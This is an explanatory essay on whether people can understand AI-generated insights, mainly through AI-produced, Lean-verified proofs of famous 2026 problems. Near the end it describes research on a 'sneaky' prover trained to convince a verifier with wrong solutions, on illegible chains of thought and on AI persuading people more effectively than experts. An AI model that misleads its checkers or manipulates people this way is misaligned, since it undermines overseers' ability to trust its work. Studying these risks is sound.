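Davidmanheim expects exhaustive search to matter less outside games. There are so many possible viruses or tiny machines that even a superintelligence could not test them all, so it would need good judgement to find the rare designs that work. He thinks that if judgement like AlphaGo's is common in such fields, AI may be able to do things that people cannot understand. The evidence from chess and Go is more hopeful, because part of what human players learned was this kind of judgement.

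### How games differ from research

Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had a large advantage because they already knew the rules, the aim of the game and what every piece could do. No new kind of piece can appear during a game, so a player can set out even a very strange plan on an ordinary board. A machine working in mathematics, however, could define new objects, prove theorems about them and use those theorems to define more objects. An expert might need years of study just to understand what the final result meant.

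AlphaZero's new ideas probably required few new prerequisites of this kind. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that distinguished two fairly similar versions of the program, and hoped these would be only slightly beyond the best human players. Their results provide little evidence about a machine whose ideas built on one another for the equivalent of 1,000 years.

Players also get quick and reliable feedback. If a grandmaster doubts one of AlphaZero's moves, he can try the alternatives against a strong program and see what goes wrong. A doctor who doubts a treatment recommended by a machine has no such quick test. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess, while people may disagree about which side effects of a treatment are acceptable.

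Games may make machines look harder to follow than they need to be. AlphaZero could not answer questions, choose examples to suit a particular player or say what a move was for. The grandmasters had limited time and saw only its preferred lines. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected them. A program that could also talk might teach them more.

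## Machine proofs that are verified but not yet understood

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs concerning two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In late November, mathematicians were still trying to understand why the theorems are true, though few doubted that they were. Unlike a chess game, a proof can define new objects and build on them, so these proofs come closer than AlphaZero's moves to the insights the argument describes.

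### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians have argued about proofs that nobody can read in full since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Suppose this were false, and take the smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They also showed that any map containing one of these arrangements could be shrunk to a smaller map that still needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that we started with the smallest such map, so no map needs five colours.

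A student can learn this plan in a lecture, but checking all the arrangements took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and no person could have repeated the work by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko questioned whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was a proof at all. He thought a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it from start to finish and see that it holds. In his view, mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying partly on an experiment, the computer run, and had changed what they meant by "proof". Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it one. This is a good reply as far as checking goes, because a reliable machine can do that in the reader's place, but readers still have to understand the proof for themselves.

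Over about eighteen months before November 2026, interviewers asked mathematicians a modern version of Tymoczko's question, which was how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean had verified but people could not understand. According to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, Jordan Ellenberg said that 20 billion tokens of Lean that nobody could read would not count as a proof for him. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thought such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first. Terence Tao pointed out that the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof.

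Some long proofs may have little in them to understand. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that every whole number up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour, but that this is impossible up to 7,825. Their proof filled 200 terabytes.

The same question is easy if we replace a² + b² = c² with a + b = c and allow a and b to be equal. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. That makes 3 blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5, so the limit is 4.

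The 200-terabyte proof applies this kind of reasoning to nearly a trillion cases. Each step is about as easy as the ones above, yet nobody can say why the limit is 7,824. As with the 549-move checkmate, there may be no reason beyond the cases themselves.

### What Lean checks

A proof in Lean begins with a statement written in code. The author then supplies the steps, and a small part of Lean called the kernel compares each one with a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel accepts them all, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Here, for example, is the identity behind the rule that the odd numbers add up to squares:

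`example (n : ℕ) : n^2 + 2*n + 1 = (n+1)^2 := by ring`

The statement comes before `:=`. With `ring`, Lean works out the algebra, and the kernel checks the result. Someone who typed this line could be sure of the identity without multiplying out the brackets.

People have also used Lean to check their own proofs. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his results in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it, and that the check confirmed the result after half a year. Scholze already understood his argument and needed Lean only to remove the doubt about whether it was correct.

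With an AI's proof, it takes more care to be sure what Lean has established. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has done much to popularise Lean among mathematicians, listed four questions to ask about any such proof, which Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*:

- Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a certain function. If someone typed it so that it covered only zeros whose real part is greater than 1, it would be easy to prove, because there are none.
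- Does the code compile? If it doesn't, there is no proof to discuss.
- Does it prove the theorem as stated? An author can skip a step by typing `sorry`, or add an axiom that assumes the very thing in question.
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Lean has had bugs, like any software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

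CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that some Lean proofs OpenAI published had flaws of this kind in their statements or assumptions. If the answers to all four questions are satisfactory, the theorem is almost certainly true. But readers can't learn from the answers why it is true, or whether a written proof published alongside the code is correct.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

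The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how thick it is) and f is an outside force, such as stirring. Most of the difficulty comes from the term (u·∇)u, which describes how the flow carries itself along and so can strengthen small swirls. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can "blow up", with its speed reaching infinity in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that Clay's official statement gives four routes to the prize, two of which allow an outside force.

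On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid starting at rest can blow up under an outside force. Its agents had found a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. The force has to be smooth, because otherwise anyone could write down a flow that blows up and choose a force that makes the equation balance. A force chosen this way will normally blow up as well. The code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* covers every positive viscosity, both for a fluid that fills all of space and for one whose motion repeats in every direction. OpenAI said it would not claim the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize for this result. Three days later, the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled".

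About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper with a Lean version, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). NPR puts the computing cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million.

Mathematicians who tried to read the paper were unimpressed. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas fit together. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

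Buckmaster is not a neutral judge. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem with AI tools, and he suspected that OpenAI had learned about their approach, which OpenAI denied. But he also criticized his own work, saying that he had rushed out his preliminary results and that they were not very well written either. None of the three said that he could not understand the ideas in OpenAI's proof.

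Five days before the announcement, Tao described how something like this could go wrong. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises his scenario, in which a company technically solves Navier–Stokes using an enormous amount of computing power but keeps the process private, so mathematics gains almost nothing.

Human mathematicians have also begun to check results before they can present them properly. Buckmaster and Alpöge published three related results on the same day as OpenAI but held back a fourth because, Buckmaster said, its Lean verification had not finished (Computational Complexity, 2026). He also said they did not yet have a presentable write-up of it.

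On 20 November, the pair posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force, which would be a stronger result. Tao considers it readable but incomplete, according to Torres. A data file needed to check a key step was missing, so nobody outside the team could verify it. By contrast, a computer had verified OpenAI's proof, but people struggled to read it.

### When the text and the code differ

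A month after OpenAI's announcement, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the 166-page text and the Lean code do not contain the same proof. They begin with a much simpler example. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relies on the claims that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor can be negative. Both claims fail at x = 0, where the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that the code compiled might have thought the original argument was sound.

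One discrepancy between the text and the code of the Navier–Stokes proof is in a lemma about a function F of two variables and a related function, N⁻¹F. The text bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the bound in the code requires the first m + 5.

Both versions work because they assume enough derivatives to make a sum over frequencies finite. F can be written as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If F has s bounded derivatives, a wave's size is at most about |k|⁻ˢ. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by |k|ᵐ, and passing from F to N⁻¹F can multiply it by a further |k|, which gives |k| to the power m + 1 − s. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite if the power is below −2. The power is −3 when s = m + 4 and −4 when s = m + 5. The code therefore assumes one more derivative than it needs, which makes its lemma slightly weaker.

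In a later step, which bounds the effect of the fluid's pressure, the code reaches a different bound from the text by a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues found both discrepancies by asking ChatGPT to compare the text with the code, though they say they also had to check the examples carefully by hand.

They do not claim that OpenAI's text is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Still, the discrepancy makes the text harder to learn from. A reader who gets stuck can't tell whether she has missed something or the text contains an error. Readers of Mochizuki's papers had the same difficulty. The code can help her only if she can find the part that corresponds to the line she is stuck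 on, and there may not be one.

Bastounis and colleagues also give a general result that translating mathematics faithfully into a formal language can be as hard as mathematics itself, because the translation has to settle every ambiguity in the text. For instance, a text might say "let n be the smallest even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes". Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the phrase refers to anything.

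Bastounis and colleagues conclude that settling ambiguities in general is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing showed that no program can do this for every program. Mathematicians arrange such problems in a hierarchy in which each level is harder than the one below, and Bastounis and colleagues place the problem of settling ambiguities above every level.

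No program, then, can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text, but a program can still translate a particular paper correctly, and a person can confirm that it has. The examples matter more in practice. If an AI system simply revises its code until it compiles, the procedure doesn't test whether the code still follows the text. If the text is wrong, the system can get its code to compile only by departing from the text.

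### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, where s can be a complex number, a number with a real and an imaginary part. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann showed that the values of s where this function equals zero determine how far the number of primes up to a given size differs from the usual estimate. He conjectured that all these zeros, apart from well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of one half. Thousands of published results assume that this conjecture is true.

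On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Instead of a paper, he released 175,187 files of Lean code containing about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

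Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its mathematics library, announced their "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Maier reports that all the files compiled, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels accepted the proof. Maier also reports that two tools confirmed that it proves the exact statement already in Mathlib, and that members of the community read the definitions to check that they express the classical hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had published the formal statement for Mathlib more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody had tailored it to suit this proof.

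The checkers also combined the proof with earlier work to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality is that, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,900. Anyone can test a number this way without learning why the inequality always holds.

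On 22 November a few of the longest checks were still running, including one Buzzard had said he was waiting for. No check had rejected the proof. Clay still listed the problem as unsolved, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Alpöge says his argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, if a zero of multiplicity m counts m times. For instance, (x − 1)³ has one zero, at x = 1, with multiplicity 3. So if you can build a polynomial of degree d with a zero of multiplicity m at every point you want to count, there are at most d/m points.

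The difficulty is that whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge on the step he thought would most surprise other mathematicians, which was Claude's suggestion to use a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X. If X is a million, that means about 1,000 lifts.

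Alpöge says he led the work to the right starting point, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. According to Mint, he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits to limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, the symmetrical functions the proof relies on. He plans to write the argument up properly and give talks about it, and he expects others to simplify it a great deal.

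Alpöge later said that the note's figure of more than 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke he had not expected people to take literally, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Many outlets had repeated the figure. He also said that the Lean code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that much of it may be unnecessary. So the page count is not evidence of how long a readable proof would be, and the theorem may need far less argument than the 17 million lines suggest.

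OpenAI has claimed a result on a third Millennium problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. On 26 October it said its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof, but first wants to be convinced that it is correct. Until outsiders can examine the proof, it is not evidence that AI can reach insights experts cannot follow, because it may be wrong.

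### Why the proofs are hard to read

Experts may struggle to understand a verified machine proof because it is badly written, because it is too long, or because it uses new ideas that they lack. More than one of these reasons may apply to the same proof. The argument about superhuman insight depends on at least some proofs being difficult for the third reason.

Bad writing explains much of why OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is hard to follow. Gómez-Serrano's complaints are ones a referee might make about a careless human author, and he expected rewriting to help. At 166 pages, the paper is not unusually long for a major result. Tao found the 79-page paper by Buckmaster and Alpöge readable, which suggests that mathematicians can follow a blowup argument if it is explained well, although that paper has different authors and covers a different version of the problem.

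The Riemann proof is also badly written. Its code has no comments to explain what each part is for, and the number theorist Andrew Granville called the release "garbled", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Claude's write-up of an earlier result shows that this was not inevitable, though that result was much smaller. The earlier result was a by-product of a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude presented it as a paper. Anthropic says that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the work to see what was new and how it related to what others had done.

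Length is a more serious problem for the Riemann proof. A mathematician who read one line of the code a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 145 years to finish. The checking program con-leche took three minutes and fifteen seconds, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The average theorem in the archive takes up only about 21 lines, though. In the interviews recorded before the announcement, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that people might fail to understand a proof because its author explained it badly or because it was too long to read in a lifetime. De Moura thought that researchers could make progress by splitting a proof up and studying it piece by piece.

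Whether the proof contains new ideas is harder to judge. The chain of theta lifts seems to be one, but Alpöge could describe it to other mathematicians in a few lines. Most of the ingredients he lists come from established parts of number theory. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Tao's first impression was that it uses much of the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. If so, experts may already know nearly all the prerequisites between them, although few if any know them all. That would be a practical gap that each specialist could help to close. It gives little support to premise 3, which says that nobody could express the result in terms that today's experts have.

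However, a first look at 17 million lines can't rule out unfamiliar ideas further in. Understanding AI concludes that the proof is too long, broad and rough to say yet whether it contains the new ideas that mathematicians hope for.

Even if it does, this would not show that a machine got so far by learning the way people do, which premise 2 requires. OpenAI's 10,000 agents did 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. But they worked in parallel for less than four days, so no agent spent longer than that on its own chain of thought, although it may have used what others had found. Alpöge and Claude took six weeks. Both companies' models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing in training, which is very different from centuries of study by one mind that forgets nothing.

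### A human proof for comparison

A long proof by a person can also take experts a long time to read. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had tried to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. Vakil had not planned to release it for another year. Brian Conrad, another Stanford mathematician, had been reading it for months, according to Torres.

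About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the draft with the help of AI models. According to thezvi, Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has many problems. Torres doesn't say whether anyone has confirmed the reported errors, and an AI model can misread a correct argument.

| | Masullo's draft | Alpöge and Claude's proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
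| Form | 940 pages of text | About 17 million lines of Lean |
| Use of AI | None | Extensive |
| Checked by computer | No | Yes |
| State in late November 2026 | Readers had reported problems | Certified, with no readable account |

Conrad is among the best-qualified readers Masullo could have had, but after months of work there was still no public verdict. Specialists spent about three years on Perelman's far shorter papers. So it would be surprising if anyone had understood Alpöge's proof within a few days, even if it contained no ideas new to them.

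Because Masullo wrote out his reasoning in a readable text, readers could question particular steps and he could answer. Mathematicians can ask Alpöge about the parts of his proof that he guided, but he may not be able to help with the rest.

By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released a draft guide to the methods in the proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Maier wrote the next day that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument.

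### Telling the explanations apart

Lean records which earlier results each proof uses, so a program could start from the final theorem, trace everything it depends on and discard the rest. If that removed most of the 819,000 theorems, much of the code's length would be clutter. The same program could find the longest chain of results in which each depends on the one before. Mathematicians could not infer study time directly from the chain's length, because Lean breaks an argument into far smaller steps than people do, and a thousand lemmas in a row might amount to one familiar idea.

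Counting the unfamiliar definitions in a proof would give a rough measure of its novelty. A program could list every definition that is in the proof but not in Mathlib, and specialists could mark the ones they recognise. Many would probably be standard concepts that nobody had yet added to the library. If a handful were left, and they took specialists a long time to learn, this would be some evidence that the proof contains ideas that experts lack. But the list would omit new ideas that don't need new definitions, such as a surprising way to combine old concepts.

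Attempts to rewrite the proofs will give the best evidence of why they are hard to understand. If a new version using only known concepts lets specialists follow the Navier–Stokes argument within a few months, bad writing was the main obstacle. If the shortest Riemann proof that anyone can find still has many thousands of pages of routine steps, the obstacle is length. The strongest evidence for superhuman insight would be a short, clearly written proof that still baffled good specialists after years of study, but no proof from 2026 is known to be like that.

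A failed rewrite would be harder to interpret. It might mean that the proof can't be simplified, or only that nobody has worked out how. Fifty years after the four-colour theorem was proved, nobody knows which is true of its proof.

Mathematicians could also show that they understand the Riemann proof by using its method. Alpöge expects that, with more time, the method will prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. If number theorists reach that result without AI, they will have learned the method well enough to adapt it, but if only Claude can do it, they will have a second proof that they can check but do not understand.

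## Whether the machine could explain its insight

One reply to premise 4 is that a machine able to find a result may also be able to teach it. A novice who would struggle alone with a research paper can learn a surprising amount in a week with a good tutor. The tutor leaves out the failed approaches, notices where the student is confused and goes back to explain whatever idea is missing. A machine could tutor every expert in a field this way. The grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero with much less help.

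To keep pace with a machine that thinks at 1,000 times human speed, experts would need teaching good enough for them to learn in two weeks what took the machine the equivalent of a forty-year career to discover. They would have more time if they needed to understand only one result.

The reply also assumes that an explanation much shorter than the original route exists, that the machine can find it, and that someone trains or at least asks the machine to explain its results.

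### Whether a shorter explanation exists

Some theorems have no short proof. If a computer could work out, from a statement's length, a limit on how long its proof could need to be, it could decide whether the statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement in ordinary mathematics. So no program can calculate such a limit, and some short statements have only enormous proofs. This doesn't show that any theorem mathematicians care about is among them.

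Even if the first proof of a result is long, a later one may be easy enough to teach. In 1799 the mathematician Paolo Ruffini published a proof that fifth-degree equations have no general formula like the one schoolchildren learn for quadratics. It filled 516 pages, few people read it, and it had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel gave a complete proof in 1824, in six pages so compressed that he published a longer version two years later.

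Évariste Galois then found a deeper reason for the result by studying the ways an equation's solutions can be rearranged, which form what he called a group. The referee for the French Academy could not follow his paper, and it appeared only in 1846, fourteen years after his death. Undergraduates now learn the argument in a form close to the one Emil Artin published in 1942, 143 years after Ruffini's book.

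Ruffini's readers lacked the concept of a group, but students today learn it in a few weeks. Most of those 143 years went into finding a good explanation rather than learning it. A machine that could find such explanations quickly might therefore save experts a lot of time.

### Digesting a proof

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides the work of solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory. In the last stage, the result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this stage the slowest and the most valuable, and the one where AI tools can help least, because it needs broad agreement. But an expert can follow a proof before the whole profession agrees on the best version.

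On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, an AI system, with work that led to the answer.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map is reversible near every input, so that nearby inputs always have different outputs, then no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are. Mathematicians test for reversibility near an input by calculating the Jacobian determinant from the map's slopes. For the maps in the conjecture, this determinant must be a nonzero constant.

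The counterexample turns three numbers into three others. Its determinant is always −2, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can do the algebra can check this, but it is hard to see why it is true. The formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant. (Tao gives 1,299, apparently a slip.) The three formulas have at most 360 coefficients between them, so it looks like an extraordinary coincidence that all of those terms vanish.

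The next day Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. Others had already begun to explain the example geometrically, and he wanted a version with as few miracles as possible. His account starts from multiplying polynomials. For instance,

x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

You can split this cubic into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which bracket you choose as the linear factor. Three different inputs to the rule "multiply the linear factor by the quadratic" therefore give the same output.

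Yet the rule can be reversed near a known pair of factors. A slight change to the cubic might move its roots to 1.001, 2.002 and 2.999. If you know the linear factor was close to x − 1, you can tell its root is now 1.001. This fails only if the linear and quadratic factors share a root, because then you can't tell which copy belongs to which factor.

The determinant detects this problem. If the factors are x − r and x² + px + q, the determinant is −(r² + pr + q), which is zero exactly when r is also a root of the quadratic. Because the determinant isn't constant, this simple rule is not yet a counterexample. Tao also lets the leading coefficients vary, which gives five numbers to choose, and then reduces the five dimensions to three by requiring two quantities to equal 1. One is a coefficient of the cubic, and the other is the resultant, which is zero when the factors share a root.

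Finally, he shows by calculation that three unrestricted numbers can label every remaining pair of factors, and that polynomial formulas convert the pairs to the numbers and back. When he writes the rule in terms of those three numbers, the result is the counterexample, apart from trivial changes of variable.

Tao isolated the key idea, that a cubic splits into factors in three ways. Readers no longer have to begin with the degree-seven formulas. He also renamed the inputs as pairs of factors, which makes the shared outputs easy to see, and linked the example to the resultant, a standard tool of algebra.

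Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why the last step works. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes another approach and explains which terms appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients. In August, Tao titled a post about another counterexample "a partial digestion", according to the What's new feed.

Even so, a puzzling machine result became largely understandable within about a day, which counts against premise 4. But this was an easy case. The counterexample fits on three lines, compared with 17 million for the Riemann proof, and algebraists already knew the ideas behind it.

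### Whether AI can do the digesting

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) thinks that current models solve problems much better than they communicate the solutions. He describes many of their proofs as cryptic, badly motivated and full of needless calculation. Tao adds that they explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. According to The Decoder, Tao suggested that AI could build libraries of rough proofs for people to refine.

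Polishing an AI's explanation further will not necessarily help readers understand it. Tao says that human authors often leave signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that readers can use to judge where to slow down. An AI can remove these signs and make every step look equally easy. Tao himself learned a great deal from struggling through the mathematician Jean Bourgain's difficult papers.

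There is some evidence that AI can help simplify a proof. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) concerns a theorem in machine learning theory that the paper's first author had already proved at length. With the help of language models, the authors compressed the proof into a short outline and looked for alternative arguments. They repeatedly removed hints from the outline and tested whether GPT-5.5 Pro could still recover the main steps, which is a useful way to find out which ideas a proof needs. One alternative led to a substantially shorter proof, which the authors checked and wrote up themselves. The models had failed to prove the theorem from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI can simplify a result that people don't yet understand.

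Time is also a problem when there are many results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes mathematicians around the world still trying to digest them the following month. If one team spent a month on each paper, it would need about sixty years. Sixty teams could finish in about a year if the papers don't build on one another.

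Cohn argues that people gain a deep understanding only by questioning, exploring and reconstructing ideas, not by passively absorbing an explanation, however skilled the teacher. A machine could choose the best exercises, but the expert would still have to do them at human speed.

### Training a model to write readable solutions

Companies can also train models to write answers that are easier to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They first rewarded a model only for reaching the correct answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People hired to judge whether each solution was right within 45 seconds became slower and less accurate.

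The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It had several rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover received an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Training rewarded it for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, and with a wrong one in the sneaky role.
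3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material and began again.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions also became easier for people to judge, although no person took part in the training. By the end, people could judge them as well as they could judge the original model's, and many more of the answers were correct. But the model still got fewer right than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that a second model could avoid it by translating the first one's rough work into a readable solution.

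The game worked when the verifier used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier used only a ten-thousandth, though better settings might have fixed this. If the gap itself caused the instability, machines far more capable than people may have trouble learning to explain their insights to us, because a prover may need feedback from a verifier that isn't too far behind it.

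In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws, sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. In any case, the 45-second test measured how well people could check solutions, and a person can spot an arithmetic mistake without learning anything new. The experiment supports the hope that machines can make their work easy to check more than the hope that they can make it easy to understand.

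### Hard text and hard ideas

Models that reason at length before answering can also produce strange text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct results, mixed languages and produced text that was hard to read. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and found that most wrote partly illegible reasoning followed by readable answers. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent when a model could use only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it answer correctly. But when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its more legible attempts were no more or less likely to succeed, so it is unclear how much the models needed the illegible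 parts.

An AI's text can be unreadable even when its ideas are not deep. Kirchner's model wrote unintelligible solutions to problems that children can solve. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) describes a theorem that AxiomProver, an AI system, proved in Lean without human help. The Lean proofs looked nothing like the paper's explanation, which uses methods that are standard for specialists.

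A machine might also have a useful concept for which people have no word. Been Kim, one of the researchers who taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters, has worked on this with language models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Kim and colleagues added an invented word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent the word, using examples of a concept such as short or incorrect answers. They then asked the model to define the word, and tested the definition by using it in a prompt in place of the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way.

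This often worked, so a model can sometimes define a concept it has learned only from examples. But the model also produced some synonyms that people considered unrelated, even though they affected the model in a similar way. A definition can evidently work for a machine without conveying anything to us. The experiment also used familiar concepts, so it shows only that the method might help with new ones.

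In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim and colleagues make the broader proposal that models should keep track of what a user understands and adapt their explanations through conversation, as a tutor does. AlphaZero could not do this. The paper does not test how much an expert could come to understand through such a conversation.

### Being convinced without understanding

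An expert may feel that they understand an insight when the explanation has only persuaded them. Live Science quotes Tao's warning that AI-generated arguments "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong. A company that trains its model on experts' ratings of how clear an explanation seemed may be training it to produce that feeling of understanding.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

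The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. In another experiment, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

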